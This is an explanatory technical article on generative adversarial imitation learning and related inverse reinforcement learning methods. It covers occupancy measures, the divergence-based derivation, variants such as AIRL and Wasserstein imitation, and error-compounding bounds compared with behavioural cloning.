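# Generative adversarial imitation learning and its interpretable variants: copying behaviour versus recovering the reward behind it

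## What can a machine learn from watching an expert?

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a machine to behave like an expert, using only recordings of the expert at work. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, designed it for a learner that has a fixed batch of recordings, cannot ask the expert for more, and gets no score for its own attempts. It is a form of imitation learning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define as acquiring a way of acting by observing proficient agents, human or otherwise. They distinguish learning how an agent does a task from learning why it does it that way. GAIL learns how the expert acts, while inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, tries to explain why by finding a reward that the expert's behaviour would maximise. Even in an environment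 with four states, a learner can copy the expert well without correctly identifying the expert's aims.

### States, policies and rewards

Both approaches describe the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent occupies a state s, takes an action a and moves to a next state s′. The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state, which depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state; the expert's policy is π_E. A reward r(s,a) scores each step. (Ho and Ermon work with a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.) Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. The value of a policy is its average discounted total,

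V(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where E_π means the average over everything that can happen when the agent follows π. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy of high value, usually by trial and error in the environment.

In a small example world, an agent starts at S, where the action "left" leads to L and "right" leads to R. From either place the only action is "on", which leads to the goal G and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent has only one real choice, so the probability p of going left fully describes its policy. If only the last step into G earns a reward, and that reward is 1, both routes have value 0.9 and every p is equally good.

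Real tasks rarely come with a simple reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver has to balance speed, following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor should get. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating how to drive is much easier than specifying a reward for it.

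### Copying the actions, or inferring the reward

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on the recorded steps to predict the expert's action from the state. If 52 of 100 recorded trips through the small world go left, the clone goes left with probability 0.52. The learner needs neither a reward nor practice in the environment. In a large world, most states never appear in the recordings, so the clone's performance depends on how well the fitted model generalises. Small errors can compound as they lead the clone into states the expert never visited.

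Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) considered using it to learn a skill from a demonstrator and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also found that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem the field has faced ever since. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that favours the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

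Abbeel and Ng turned the idea into a way of training a policy. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(s) = w·φ(s), where φ might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and w holds the unknown weights. The value of a policy then equals w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. The procedure goes round a loop:

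1. Begin with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Use reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Stop when the margin falls below a small number ε; otherwise return to step 2.

A suitable mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within ε of the expert's. Its value is therefore within ε of the expert's under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones. Abbeel and Ng said that their algorithm need not find the true reward, because the guarantee rests on matching features. Their paper is one of the founding papers of inverse reinforcement learning, but the result it proved is about imitation.

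### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can produce the same feature totals, so matching features doesn't determine which policy to choose. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used a principle from statistics to choose among the distributions that fit the data. They took the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. When each action has only one possible outcome, this makes the probability of a whole path proportional to e raised to the path's total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and paths with higher reward are exponentially more likely.

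The researchers tested the method on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which they mapped onto a road network of more than 300,000 segments. The model learned a single set of weights, used for every destination, on 22 features such as road type, speed and kind of turn. It then predicted the route of each withheld trip from its start and destination. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 72.4% for a baseline that always chose the quickest route by expected travel time. That is a modest gain, but the weights also showed how strongly the drivers seemed to favour or avoid different roads and turns, which the baseline could not do.

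A road map is an unusually tidy world, because turning left reliably takes the car left. When outcomes are uncertain, the entropy of a whole path mixes the agent's choices with the environment's luck. Maximising it favours actions with unpredictable and possibly risky results, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show by splitting the formula into those two parts. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had removed the problem by counting only the randomness in the actions, each conditioned on what the agent knows when it acts. In its discounted form, the causal entropy of a policy is

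H(π) = E_π[ Σ_t −γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) ].

"Causal" means that an action may depend on past and present states but not on future ones. In the small world, only the choice at S is random, so H(π) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). This entropy is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals log 2 (about 0.69), and is zero for an agent that always takes the same road.

Under this model, the expert usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its long-run value, which is calculated assuming the expert will make later choices in the same way. For the two routes, the log of the odds p/(1−p) equals the difference between their discounted rewards. An expert who goes left three times in four would therefore value the left route more by log 3, about 1.1, while one who splits evenly would value both routes the same.

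The softening matters when the expert is imperfect. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey generated five deliberately noisy demonstrations of a simulated helicopter hovering, then fitted both their causal-entropy model and an earlier method that looks for a cost under which the demonstrations are optimal. The earlier method did badly because no cost made the noisy demonstrations optimal. Measured by the original cost, the controller derived from the causal-entropy model's cost did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

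Ho and Ermon adopted this version of IRL, and their statement of it is the one to keep in mind. The method looks for the cost c that solves

max_c { min_π ( E_π[c(s,a)] − H(π) ) − E_{π_E}[c(s,a)] }.

The inner minimum is a reinforcement learning problem of finding the policy that does best under the candidate cost, with a bonus for randomness. The outer maximum changes the cost function to give the expert a low cost and that policy a high one. For example, if the cost is a weighted sum of features and the expert covers more motorway miles than the current policy, the method lowers the weight on motorway miles and solves for the policy again. The principle is still in use, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to models of very large populations of interacting agents.

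### What the recordings contain

Feature totals depend on which features someone chose. A finer description of behaviour needs no such choice: count how often the policy reaches each state-action pair, and discount later visits just as the value discounts later rewards. This is the occupancy measure,

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π).

In the small world, the agent is always at S at time 0, so the two state-action pairs there have occupancies p and 1−p. At time 1, it is at L with probability p or at R with probability 1−p, and the discount multiplies both probabilities by 0.9.

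| State and action | Left with probability p | Expert, p = 0.5 | Always left, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | p | 0.5 | 1 |
| S, right | 1−p | 0.5 | 0 |
| L, on | 0.9p | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| R, on | 0.9(1−p) | 0.45 | 0 |

Each column adds up to 1.9, so the entries are discounted visit counts, not probabilities; dividing them by 1.9 would give a probability distribution. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) sets out the two properties that make the measure useful. It determines the value of a policy under any reward, because V(π) = Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a), summed over all state-action pairs. It also determines the policy, because the probability of taking an action in a state is the occupancy of that pair divided by the total for the state. For the expert at S, that gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The division works only in states the policy reaches.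 The always-left column has only zeros at R, so if there were several actions to choose from there, we could not tell from the table how the policy chooses among them.

Demonstrations are a sample from the expert's occupancy measure, and with enough of them a learner can estimate the middle column closely. That column can be summarised by a policy, which describes what the expert did (go left half the time), or by a reward, which describes what the expert was after. Recovering the reward takes a further assumption about how choices relate to aims, such as the softened optimiser above. How good a learner looks depends on which summary it is judged by. Suppose the expert cared only about reaching G. A learner that always goes left is a poor copy, since half the expert's behaviour is missing from its column, but it earns 0.9, the same as the expert. Identical recordings could also have come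 from an expert who had some reason for using both roads, and in that case the learner has missed that reason.

Whether to copy an expert's behaviour or recover the reward behind it depends on the purpose. Abbeel and Ng appealed to reinforcement learning's presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that economists and cognitive scientists often study a recovered reward for its own sake, whereas machine learning researchers more commonly use IRL to imitate or forecast behaviour.

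### The price of the inner loop

IRL was an inefficient way to get imitation alone, because every adjustment to the candidate reward required solving a new reinforcement learning problem. This is manageable on a road network with a known map, where a computer can work backwards from the destination to calculate the value of each segment. A robot without a reliable model of its own dynamics has to learn by trial and error, and must run new trials for each candidate reward.

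Swamy and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of interactions standard IRL needs grows as |A|^T, where |A| is the number of actions available at each of T steps. That is the requirement even if the learner may fall short of the expert by half the best achievable value. For two actions and thirty steps, |A|^T is about a billion. Such a problem resembles a combination lock, where only one sequence of moves is rewarded and nothing along the way shows the learner that it is getting closer. Typical problems are easier, but the result shows what is odd about replacing the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert with the harder problem of learning from a reward, which must be solved many times. Swamy and colleagues propose starting some of the learner's attempts from states in the expert's recordings. They count GAIL among the methods this would speed up, which suggests that GAIL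 did not remove the difficulty of exploration.

In 2008, Syed and colleagues avoided the loop by solving for the learner's occupancy measure directly, as a single linear program. Their method ran up to a hundred times faster than the earlier one they compared it with. But it needs a full description of the dynamics and a separate variable for every state-action pair, which rules out a walking robot with continuous joint angles. After GAIL, Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, merged the two loops into one while still estimating a reward. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a small update to the cost and policy after each new piece of expert data.

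Researchers often judged IRL algorithms by the policies they produced, and a reward or cost function alone does not tell a learner how to act. Ho and Ermon argued that if the goal is a policy, it should be possible to train it directly, without first recovering the reward.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) adapts the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which had produced realistic images. Two neural networks are trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of these and real photographs, and for each picture x it outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that the generator made it. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise E_gen[log D(x)] + E_real[log(1 − D(x))], which improves its ability to tell the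 two apart, and adjusting the generator to lower the same quantity. Against a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_gen(x)/(p_gen(x) + p_real(x)), where p_gen and p_real are the probabilities of x under the generator and in the real data. This output is one half everywhere exactly when the two distributions are the same. Nobody has to specify what makes a face look real, because the discriminator learns to judge this from examples and gets better at it as the generator improves. GAIL uses state-action pairs instead of pictures.

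## How does GAIL copy an expert without being given a reward?

Ho and Ermon arrived at using state-action pairs in place of pictures through a derivation that starts from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They considered running IRL with no restriction on the form of the cost, then running reinforcement learning on the resulting cost. They found that the policy this produces also solves a more direct problem, which compares the learner's occupancy measure with the expert's. GAIL uses samples to solve a version of that problem.

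### From policies to visit counts

The derivation works with occupancy measures because expected cost is linear in ρ, whereas the same quantity written in terms of π multiplies together action probabilities from many steps. Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy, though. The entries cannot be negative, and visits have to balance. For every state s,

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} P(s|s′,a) ρ(s′,a),

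where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side counts discounted visits to s. The right side adds up the visits that begin there and those that flow in from other states. In the small world with two routes, L must therefore have 0.9 times the occupancy of going left at S. A table with 0.5 for going left and 0.9 for L breaks the rule, because it puts the agent at L more often than the agent goes there.

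Syed and colleagues proved that every table obeying these rules belongs to exactly one stationary policy, a policy whose action probabilities do not change over time. Strictly, this holds only if the policy reaches every state. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019) ensure this in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* by assuming that an episode has some chance of starting in any state.

We can now search over tables instead of policies, which is easier. The average of two valid tables is also valid. For example, averaging always-left with always-right gives the column of the expert who splits evenly. Ho and Ermon show that the causal entropy is a strictly concave function of the table, like a dome with a single peak, so only one table minimises a linear cost minus the entropy.

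### What IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces

With complete freedom over the cost, IRL can overfit a finite set of recordings by giving a low cost to the recorded pairs and a high cost to everything else. Ho and Ermon therefore subtract a penalty ψ(c), a convex function that makes some cost functions less eligible than others. IRL then looks for the cost that solves

max_c { −ψ(c) + min_π ( E_π[c(s,a)] − H(π) ) − E_{π_E}[c(s,a)] }.

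Their central result, Proposition 3.2, is that reinforcement learning on this cost gives the policy that solves

min_π { −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_{π_E}) }.

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Applied to the difference between the two tables, it is

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_{π_E}) = max_c { Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_{π_E}(s,a)) c(s,a) − ψ(c) }.

ψ* is the largest amount by which the learner's cost can exceed the expert's under any cost function, after subtracting that function's penalty, ψ. A small value means that no eligible cost function separates the two much. So ψ* measures how different the two behaviours are, and the choice of ψ determines which differences count.

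The proof puts the table and the cost into one function,

L(ρ, c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ(s,a) − ρ_{π_E}(s,a)) c(s,a).

L defines a game in which one player picks ρ to make L small and the other picks c to make it large. In IRL the cost player moves first and the policy player gives the best reply. In the direct problem the policy player moves first. Because L curves upwards in ρ and downwards in c, a classical minimax theorem guarantees that both orders have the same value, which is not true of every game. The cost from IRL and the table from the direct problem then form a saddle point, where neither player gains by changing, so the table is a best reply to that cost. Reinforcement learning on the IRL cost also finds a best reply, and strict concavity of the entropy allows only one, so the two policies are the same.

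The simplest case is a constant ψ, which treats all cost functions alike. The direct problem is then to find the table with the highest entropy that equals the expert's at every state-action pair. Only the expert's own table meets this condition, so the learner matches the expert exactly. The costs are the dual variables for these matching constraints. If the expert goes left three times in four, a learner that maximises entropy with no costs would instead split evenly. For it to go left with probability 0.75, the cost of going left must be lower than the cost of going right by log 3, or about 1.1. This is the same preference that the expert has under the maximum causal entropy model. Classic IRL searches for these costs in its computationally intensive loop.

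### Too exact, or too coarse

A constant penalty does not work in practice. One of Ho and Ermon's test tasks uses a simulated humanoid whose state has 376 numbers and whose action has 17. Their largest set of recordings for it held 240 trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, or about 12,000 pairs in total. Nearly all the pairs the expert might visit are missing from such a sample. Under exact matching, the learner could not visit those pairs either, even though they are missing only because the recordings are finite. Exact matching would also impose one constraint for every state-action pair, which is far too many for a neural network policy.

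Restricting the costs to a small class has the opposite fault. Let ψ be zero for cost functions in a chosen class and infinite for all others. Then ψ* is the largest gap in cost between learner and expert under any function in the class. If the class contains weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most one, this gap is the distance between the learner's and the expert's vectors of feature totals. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is therefore a special case of the framework, as is the method of Syed and colleagues, which uses non-negative weights that add up to one. These methods scale, and Ho, Gupta and Ermon had used them to train neural network policies with hundreds of inputs.

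But such a class can't distinguish policies that differ only in ways its features don't record. If the only feature in the small world records the step into G, every policy scores 0.9 on it, so the distance between always-left and an expert who splits evenly is zero. A feature for visiting L would reveal the difference, but someone would have to know in advance that it mattered. Ho and Ermon attribute this failure to the implicit IRL step, which has to express the expert's behaviour as a cost from the class. If no cost in the class explains the expert well, the policy trained on the chosen cost will not resemble the expert.

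### A penalty that becomes a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that would rule out very few cost functions and still give a distance that large problems could handle. They proposed

ψ_GA(c) = E_{π_E}[ g(c(s,a)) ] if c is negative everywhere, and +∞ otherwise,

with g(x) = −x − log(1 − e^x). The function g is lowest at x = −log 2, about −0.69, and rises without limit as x approaches zero. Zero is the upper limit for costs here, so the penalty is severe for a cost function that charges the expert close to the maximum. It grows more gently as the expert's costs become very negative. Because the penalty is an average over the expert's own data, it adapts to whatever the expert did, and nobody has to choose features.

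The reason for this formula appears in the conjugate. At a single state-action pair, the quantity to maximise is

ρ_π c − ρ_{π_E} c − ρ_{π_E} g(c) = ρ_π c + ρ_{π_E} log(1 − e^c),

because the −x in g cancels the second term. Now write D for e^c, which lies between 0 and 1 because c is negative. Adding up over all pairs gives

ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_{π_E}) = max_D { E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_{π_E}[log(1 − D(s,a))] }.

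This is the objective of the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, with D(s,a) as the probability that the pair came from the learner. The cost function that best separates learner from expert is the logarithm of the best classifier. Pairs that clearly came from the learner cost nearly zero, the most they can, and pairs typical of the expert cost much less. (Many later papers swap the labels, so that D is the probability that the pair came from the expert.)

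As with images, the best discriminator is D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_{π_E}). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that when each table adds up to one, putting this back into the objective gives −log 4 + 2 JS(ρ_π, ρ_{π_E}), where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/M) over samples from P. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical, and it reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap at all. Ho and Ermon leave out the halves, which changes only the scale. In their notation, GAIL solves

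min_π { JS(ρ_π, ρ_{π_E}) − λH(π) },

where λ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. With λ at zero, the best possible policy matches the expert exactly. A positive λ pulls the learner towards randomness, even when the expert is less random. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except one, a simulated arm that reaches for a target. Proposition 3.2 relies on the entropy term, so what they mostly ran was plain occupancy matching, with a looser connection to maximum causal entropy IRL than the derivation suggests.

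The theory also allows D to be any function, including one that memorises the recordings and attributes every other pair to the learner. That would bring back the problem with exact matching. In practice, D is a neural network trained on samples, and GAIL relies on it to treat similar pairs similarly. Researchers still have to keep it from memorising the recordings. *PDM* (2026), a paper that uses occupancy matching to train legged robots, reports that randomness in the learner's trial runs keeps the discriminator from overfitting, but that too much random variation in the actions makes the discriminator's signal less informative.

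### The algorithm

GAIL trains a policy π_θ and a discriminator D_w, where θ and w are the weights of two neural networks. Both start with random weights, and training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it produces. Ho and Ermon collected 5,000 pairs per round on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, and 50,000 on most of the harder ones.
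2. Adjust w by one gradient step to raise the average of log D over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's recorded pairs.
3. Treat log D(s,a) as the cost of each pair, and adjust θ by one step of trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) to lower the policy's expected total cost, with the entropy bonus if λ is positive.

GAIL's learner has no model of how the environment turns an action into the next state, so it cannot follow the discriminator's gradient back to its own weights, as an image generator can. Step 3 therefore uses reinforcement learning. For each state-action pair in the trial runs, the algorithm adds up the costs from that point onwards. It then shifts probability from actions with high totals to actions with low totals.

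These totals also distinguish GAIL from behavioural cloning. Cloning scores each action separately, in states from the expert's recordings. In GAIL, an action that looks harmless but leads the robot into an unfamiliar position has a high total, because the pairs that follow do not look like the expert's. The learner reaches such positions during training, so it can learn to avoid or recover from them.

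TRPO is a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy may change in one step. It measures the change by the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states in the trial runs. Ho and Ermon use it because gradients estimated from samples are noisy, and a large step in a bad direction could ruin the policy. Small steps also suit GAIL because it updates the cost function after each policy step, whereas classic IRL solves the full reinforcement learning problem for each cost function.

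A classifier gives the learner a number for every step it takes, even though nobody has supplied a reward. The meaning of that number depends on what the learner is currently doing.

### One update, worked through

In the small world, suppose the learner goes left with probability 0.8 and the expert with probability 0.5. At S, the occupancies of going left are 0.8 and 0.5, and those of going right are 0.2 and 0.5. The best discriminator therefore gives

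D(S, left) = 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 and D(S, right) = 0.2/0.7 = 0.286.

The costs are the logarithms, −0.49 for left and −1.25 for right. At the next step, the occupancies are 0.72 and 0.45 at L, and 0.18 and 0.45 at R. These give the same two ratios, and so the same costs. With a discount factor of 0.9 on the second step, the total cost is −0.92 for the left route and −2.38 for the right. The right route's cost is lower by 1.46, so the policy step makes going right more likely.

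Suppose that each policy step lowers the probability of going left by 0.1, and that the discriminator then adjusts fully to the new policy.

| Learner's probability of left | D(S, left) | D(S, right) | Cost of left at S | Cost of right at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.615 | 0.286 | −0.49 | −1.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.583 | 0.375 | −0.54 | −0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.444 | −0.61 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

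The gap between the costs shrinks as the learner behaves more like the expert. When the discriminator outputs 0.5, it can't tell the learner from the expert, so both routes have the same cost and the policy gets no signal to change. Because this final cost is the same for every action, it doesn't show what the expert wanted.

The first row also shows why the policy should not optimise each cost fully. With costs of −0.49 and −1.25, the best policy always goes right. If the learner adopted this policy, the discriminator would attribute every left turn to the expert. The cost of going left would then fall without limit, and the learner would switch to always going left. Updating the policy in small steps lets the learner settle on a mix of the two.

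### Other ways to measure the difference

Ho and Ermon's framework also works with divergences other than Jensen-Shannon. Their appendix shows how to turn a family of classification losses into penalties like ψ_GA. The logistic loss, the standard one for training a classifier to output probabilities, leads to GAIL. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) extends the construction to f-divergences, which have the form Σ Q f(P/Q) for a convex function f. The family includes Jensen-Shannon and both directions of the KL divergence. KL is very large in the forward direction, KL(ρ_{π_E}‖ρ_π), if the learner misses something the expert does, and in the reverse direction, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_{π_E}), if the learner does something the expert would not.

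Changing the divergence changes the reward computed from the same discriminator. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine developed after GAIL, minimises the reverse KL by using the reward log(1 − D) − log D, the logarithm of the expert's occupancy over the learner's. Ghasemipour and colleagues devised a forward version, FAIRL, which multiplies the negative of that logarithm by the ratio itself. For the learner that goes left with probability 0.8, the three methods give these rewards at S:

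| Method | Divergence | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon | 0.49 | 1.25 |
| AIRL | Reverse KL | −0.47 | 0.92 |
| FAIRL | Forward KL | 0.29 | −2.29 |

GAIL and AIRL both push the learner towards the right-hand route. FAIRL's reward favours the left route, which the learner already overuses, so a small policy step would take the learner further from the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that the unusual shape of this reward makes a policy cover the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards. FAIRL performed about as well as AIRL on four simulated robots, so the two-route example does not predict how it behaves on larger problems.

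Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to find out why adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning. Both FAIRL and cloning minimise a forward KL divergence, but cloning compares only action probabilities in states the expert visited, while FAIRL also compares which states the learner and the expert visit. With four demonstrations on the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, FAIRL 7,924 and AIRL 8,043. They conclude that matching the expert's states accounts for most of the advantage, and the large gap supports this. However, the cloning baseline looks weak, since its score on the Walker robot fell from 1,804 to 726 when demonstrations rose from 4 to 32.

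If a policy is flexible enough to match the expert exactly, the best policy is the same under all these divergences. Otherwise, it can depend on which divergence is used. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, consider an expert who steers round a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The learner's steering angle follows a bell curve of fixed width, so it can't reproduce both habits. Forward KL favours a curve wide or central enough to cover both, and the learner drives into the tree. Reverse KL favours choosing one side. In their experiments, learners trained with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon blended the expert's options, while those trained with reverse KL picked one.

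Researchers disagree about whether GAIL tends to cover all of the expert's behaviours or settle on one. Ke and colleagues class the Jensen-Shannon divergence with those that favour covering them all, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues group GAIL with AIRL as more likely to settle on one. Since the Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, it limits the penalty both for missing what the expert does and for doing what the expert doesn't, and GAIL's tendency probably depends on the policy and the data. The survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents GAIL as minimising the reverse KL, which describes AIRL better.

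All f-divergences compare two distributions one state-action pair at a time, which is a problem when the distributions barely overlap. Early in training, a robot learning to walk mostly falls over, which the expert never does. A perfect discriminator would assign D = 1 to everything the learner does, so every cost would be log 1 = 0, whether the robot lay flat or almost stood up. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the signal fades when the learner most needs guidance.

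The Wasserstein distance avoids this because it measures how far probability mass would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Almost standing is then closer to walking than lying flat is. Xiao and colleagues show that this distance also fits Ho and Ermon's framework and derive the corresponding penalty. Their method resembles feature matching with a much larger class of rewards. It allows any reward function whose value changes no faster than the distance between state-action pairs, and looks for the one that most favours the expert over the learner. Instead of a classifier, they train a network to approximate that function and use its output directly as the reward.

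The difficulty moves to enforcing the limit on how fast the reward changes and choosing the distance. Zhu and colleagues describe two alternatives that calculate a matching between learner and expert samples. Sinkhorn imitation learning computes a soft matching but is sensitive to its settings. Primal Wasserstein imitation learning matches greedily and needs no adversarial training, but its reward depends on what happened earlier in the episode. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe that the measured distance from a state to an expert's state can be small even when the agent cannot reach the expert's state from there. They first use a small amount of random movement to learn a representation in which states are close if the agent can get from one to the other, then measure distance in that representation.

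### Learning without the expert's actions

GAIL requires a record of the expert's action at each step, but a video of a person performing a task does not show the forces in their muscles. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) adapts the method to recordings of states alone. Its version, GAIfO, replaces the state-action pair (s,a) with the transition (s,s′). The discriminator classifies each transition as the learner's or the expert's, and TRPO updates the policy using log D(s,s′) as the cost. When learning from images, the discriminator receives three consecutive frames, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving.

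The derivation carries over to GAIfO, except that several policies can produce the same table of transitions, whereas a table of state-action visits belongs to only one policy. If two actions in the small world both led from S to L, GAIfO could not determine which one the expert preferred. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment as the expert. They also leave the entropy term out of their analysis. On simulated tasks with simple state descriptions, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, which had access to the expert's actions.

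Dropping the actions also allows a wider choice of experts. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a slow robot learning from a fast one. The slow robot cannot reproduce the fast one's behaviour by copying its actions, and it may be unable to make some of the same transitions. Methods for this case often compare only how frequently the two robots visit each state, which is an even coarser description of behaviour. If the state records only position, two robots circling a track at a steady speed in opposite directions have the same distribution of states.

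## How well does GAIL imitate, and where does its training go wrong?

A learner that copied the expert's occupancy measure exactly would earn as much as the expert under any reward function. No learner gets an exact copy from a finite set of recordings, so its performance depends on how much reward it loses through a small mismatch. Behavioural cloning can lose a great deal because its errors compound.

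### How small errors add up

Take a cloned driving policy that slips with probability 0.001 at each step, on a run of 100 steps. If it corrects every slip at once, it spends 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps off course on average. Now suppose that a slip takes the car somewhere the recordings never covered, and the policy never finds its way back. It is still on course after t steps with probability 0.999^t, so the average number of steps off course is

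Σ_{t=1}^{100} (1 − 0.999^t) ≈ 4.9.

That is almost fifty times as many, even though both policies slip at the same rate. The gap widens over longer runs. Over 1,000 steps, the policy that recovers is off course for 1 step on average, and the one that doesn't is off course for about 368.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the general result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, crediting earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each of T steps has a cost between 0 and 1. The policy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, which is 10 in the 100-step example. The excess is that large in some problems, so improving the bound requires further assumptions.

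The growth can be much slower if ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. The learner's total shortfall against the expert is then at most uTε, where u is the largest shortfall that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total shortfall grows only in proportion to T. When even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. Ross and colleagues devised DAgger to train a policy on the states it visits itself. The learner acts, the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far.

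GAIL can't ask an expert for help, but its practice runs also show where the learner's mistakes lead. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a cliff to explain why this helps. The expert never steps off, and anyone who does is stuck at the bottom for the rest of the run. A clone might step off with probability 0.1 at the first of 100 steps and make no other mistakes. Its error rate averaged over the 100 states in a recording is only 0.001, so it looks nearly perfect in training. In use, it has a one in ten chance of spending the run at the bottom, for an average of 10 steps there per run.

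A comparison of occupancy measures would include all those steps at the bottom, where the expert never goes. To bring the average mismatch per step down to 0.001, the learner could step off in only about one run in 1,000, losing an average of 0.1 steps per run. Swamy and colleagues show that an error of ε reduces performance by at most on the order of εT for methods that match occupancy and εT² for cloning, and they give examples that reach each limit. GAIL matches occupancy or solves a closely related problem.

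However, the two values of ε measure different things, and a small mismatch in occupancy is much harder to achieve than a small error rate in cloning. On the cliff, slips have to become rarer as runs get longer, whichever method trains the policy, so an unforgiving task is still hard for GAIL despite its better bound. The better bound means that the quantity GAIL minimises reflects the damage from slips, whereas cloning's error rate can be low even when the damage is large.

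With discounting, 1/(1−γ) plays the part of T. This effective horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove that the loss can grow with the square of the effective horizon for cloning, and only in proportion to it for GAIL. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reaches the same conclusion with explicit constants. If the largest reward per step is r_max, the two limits are

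cloning: r_max √(ε/2) [ 1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)² ],

GAIL: r_max √(2ε) / (1−γ).

For cloning, ε is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. For GAIL, ε is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The GAIL result also assumes a well-trained discriminator. When γ = 0.99 and ε is the same for both methods, the limit for cloning is 50 times higher than the limit for GAIL.

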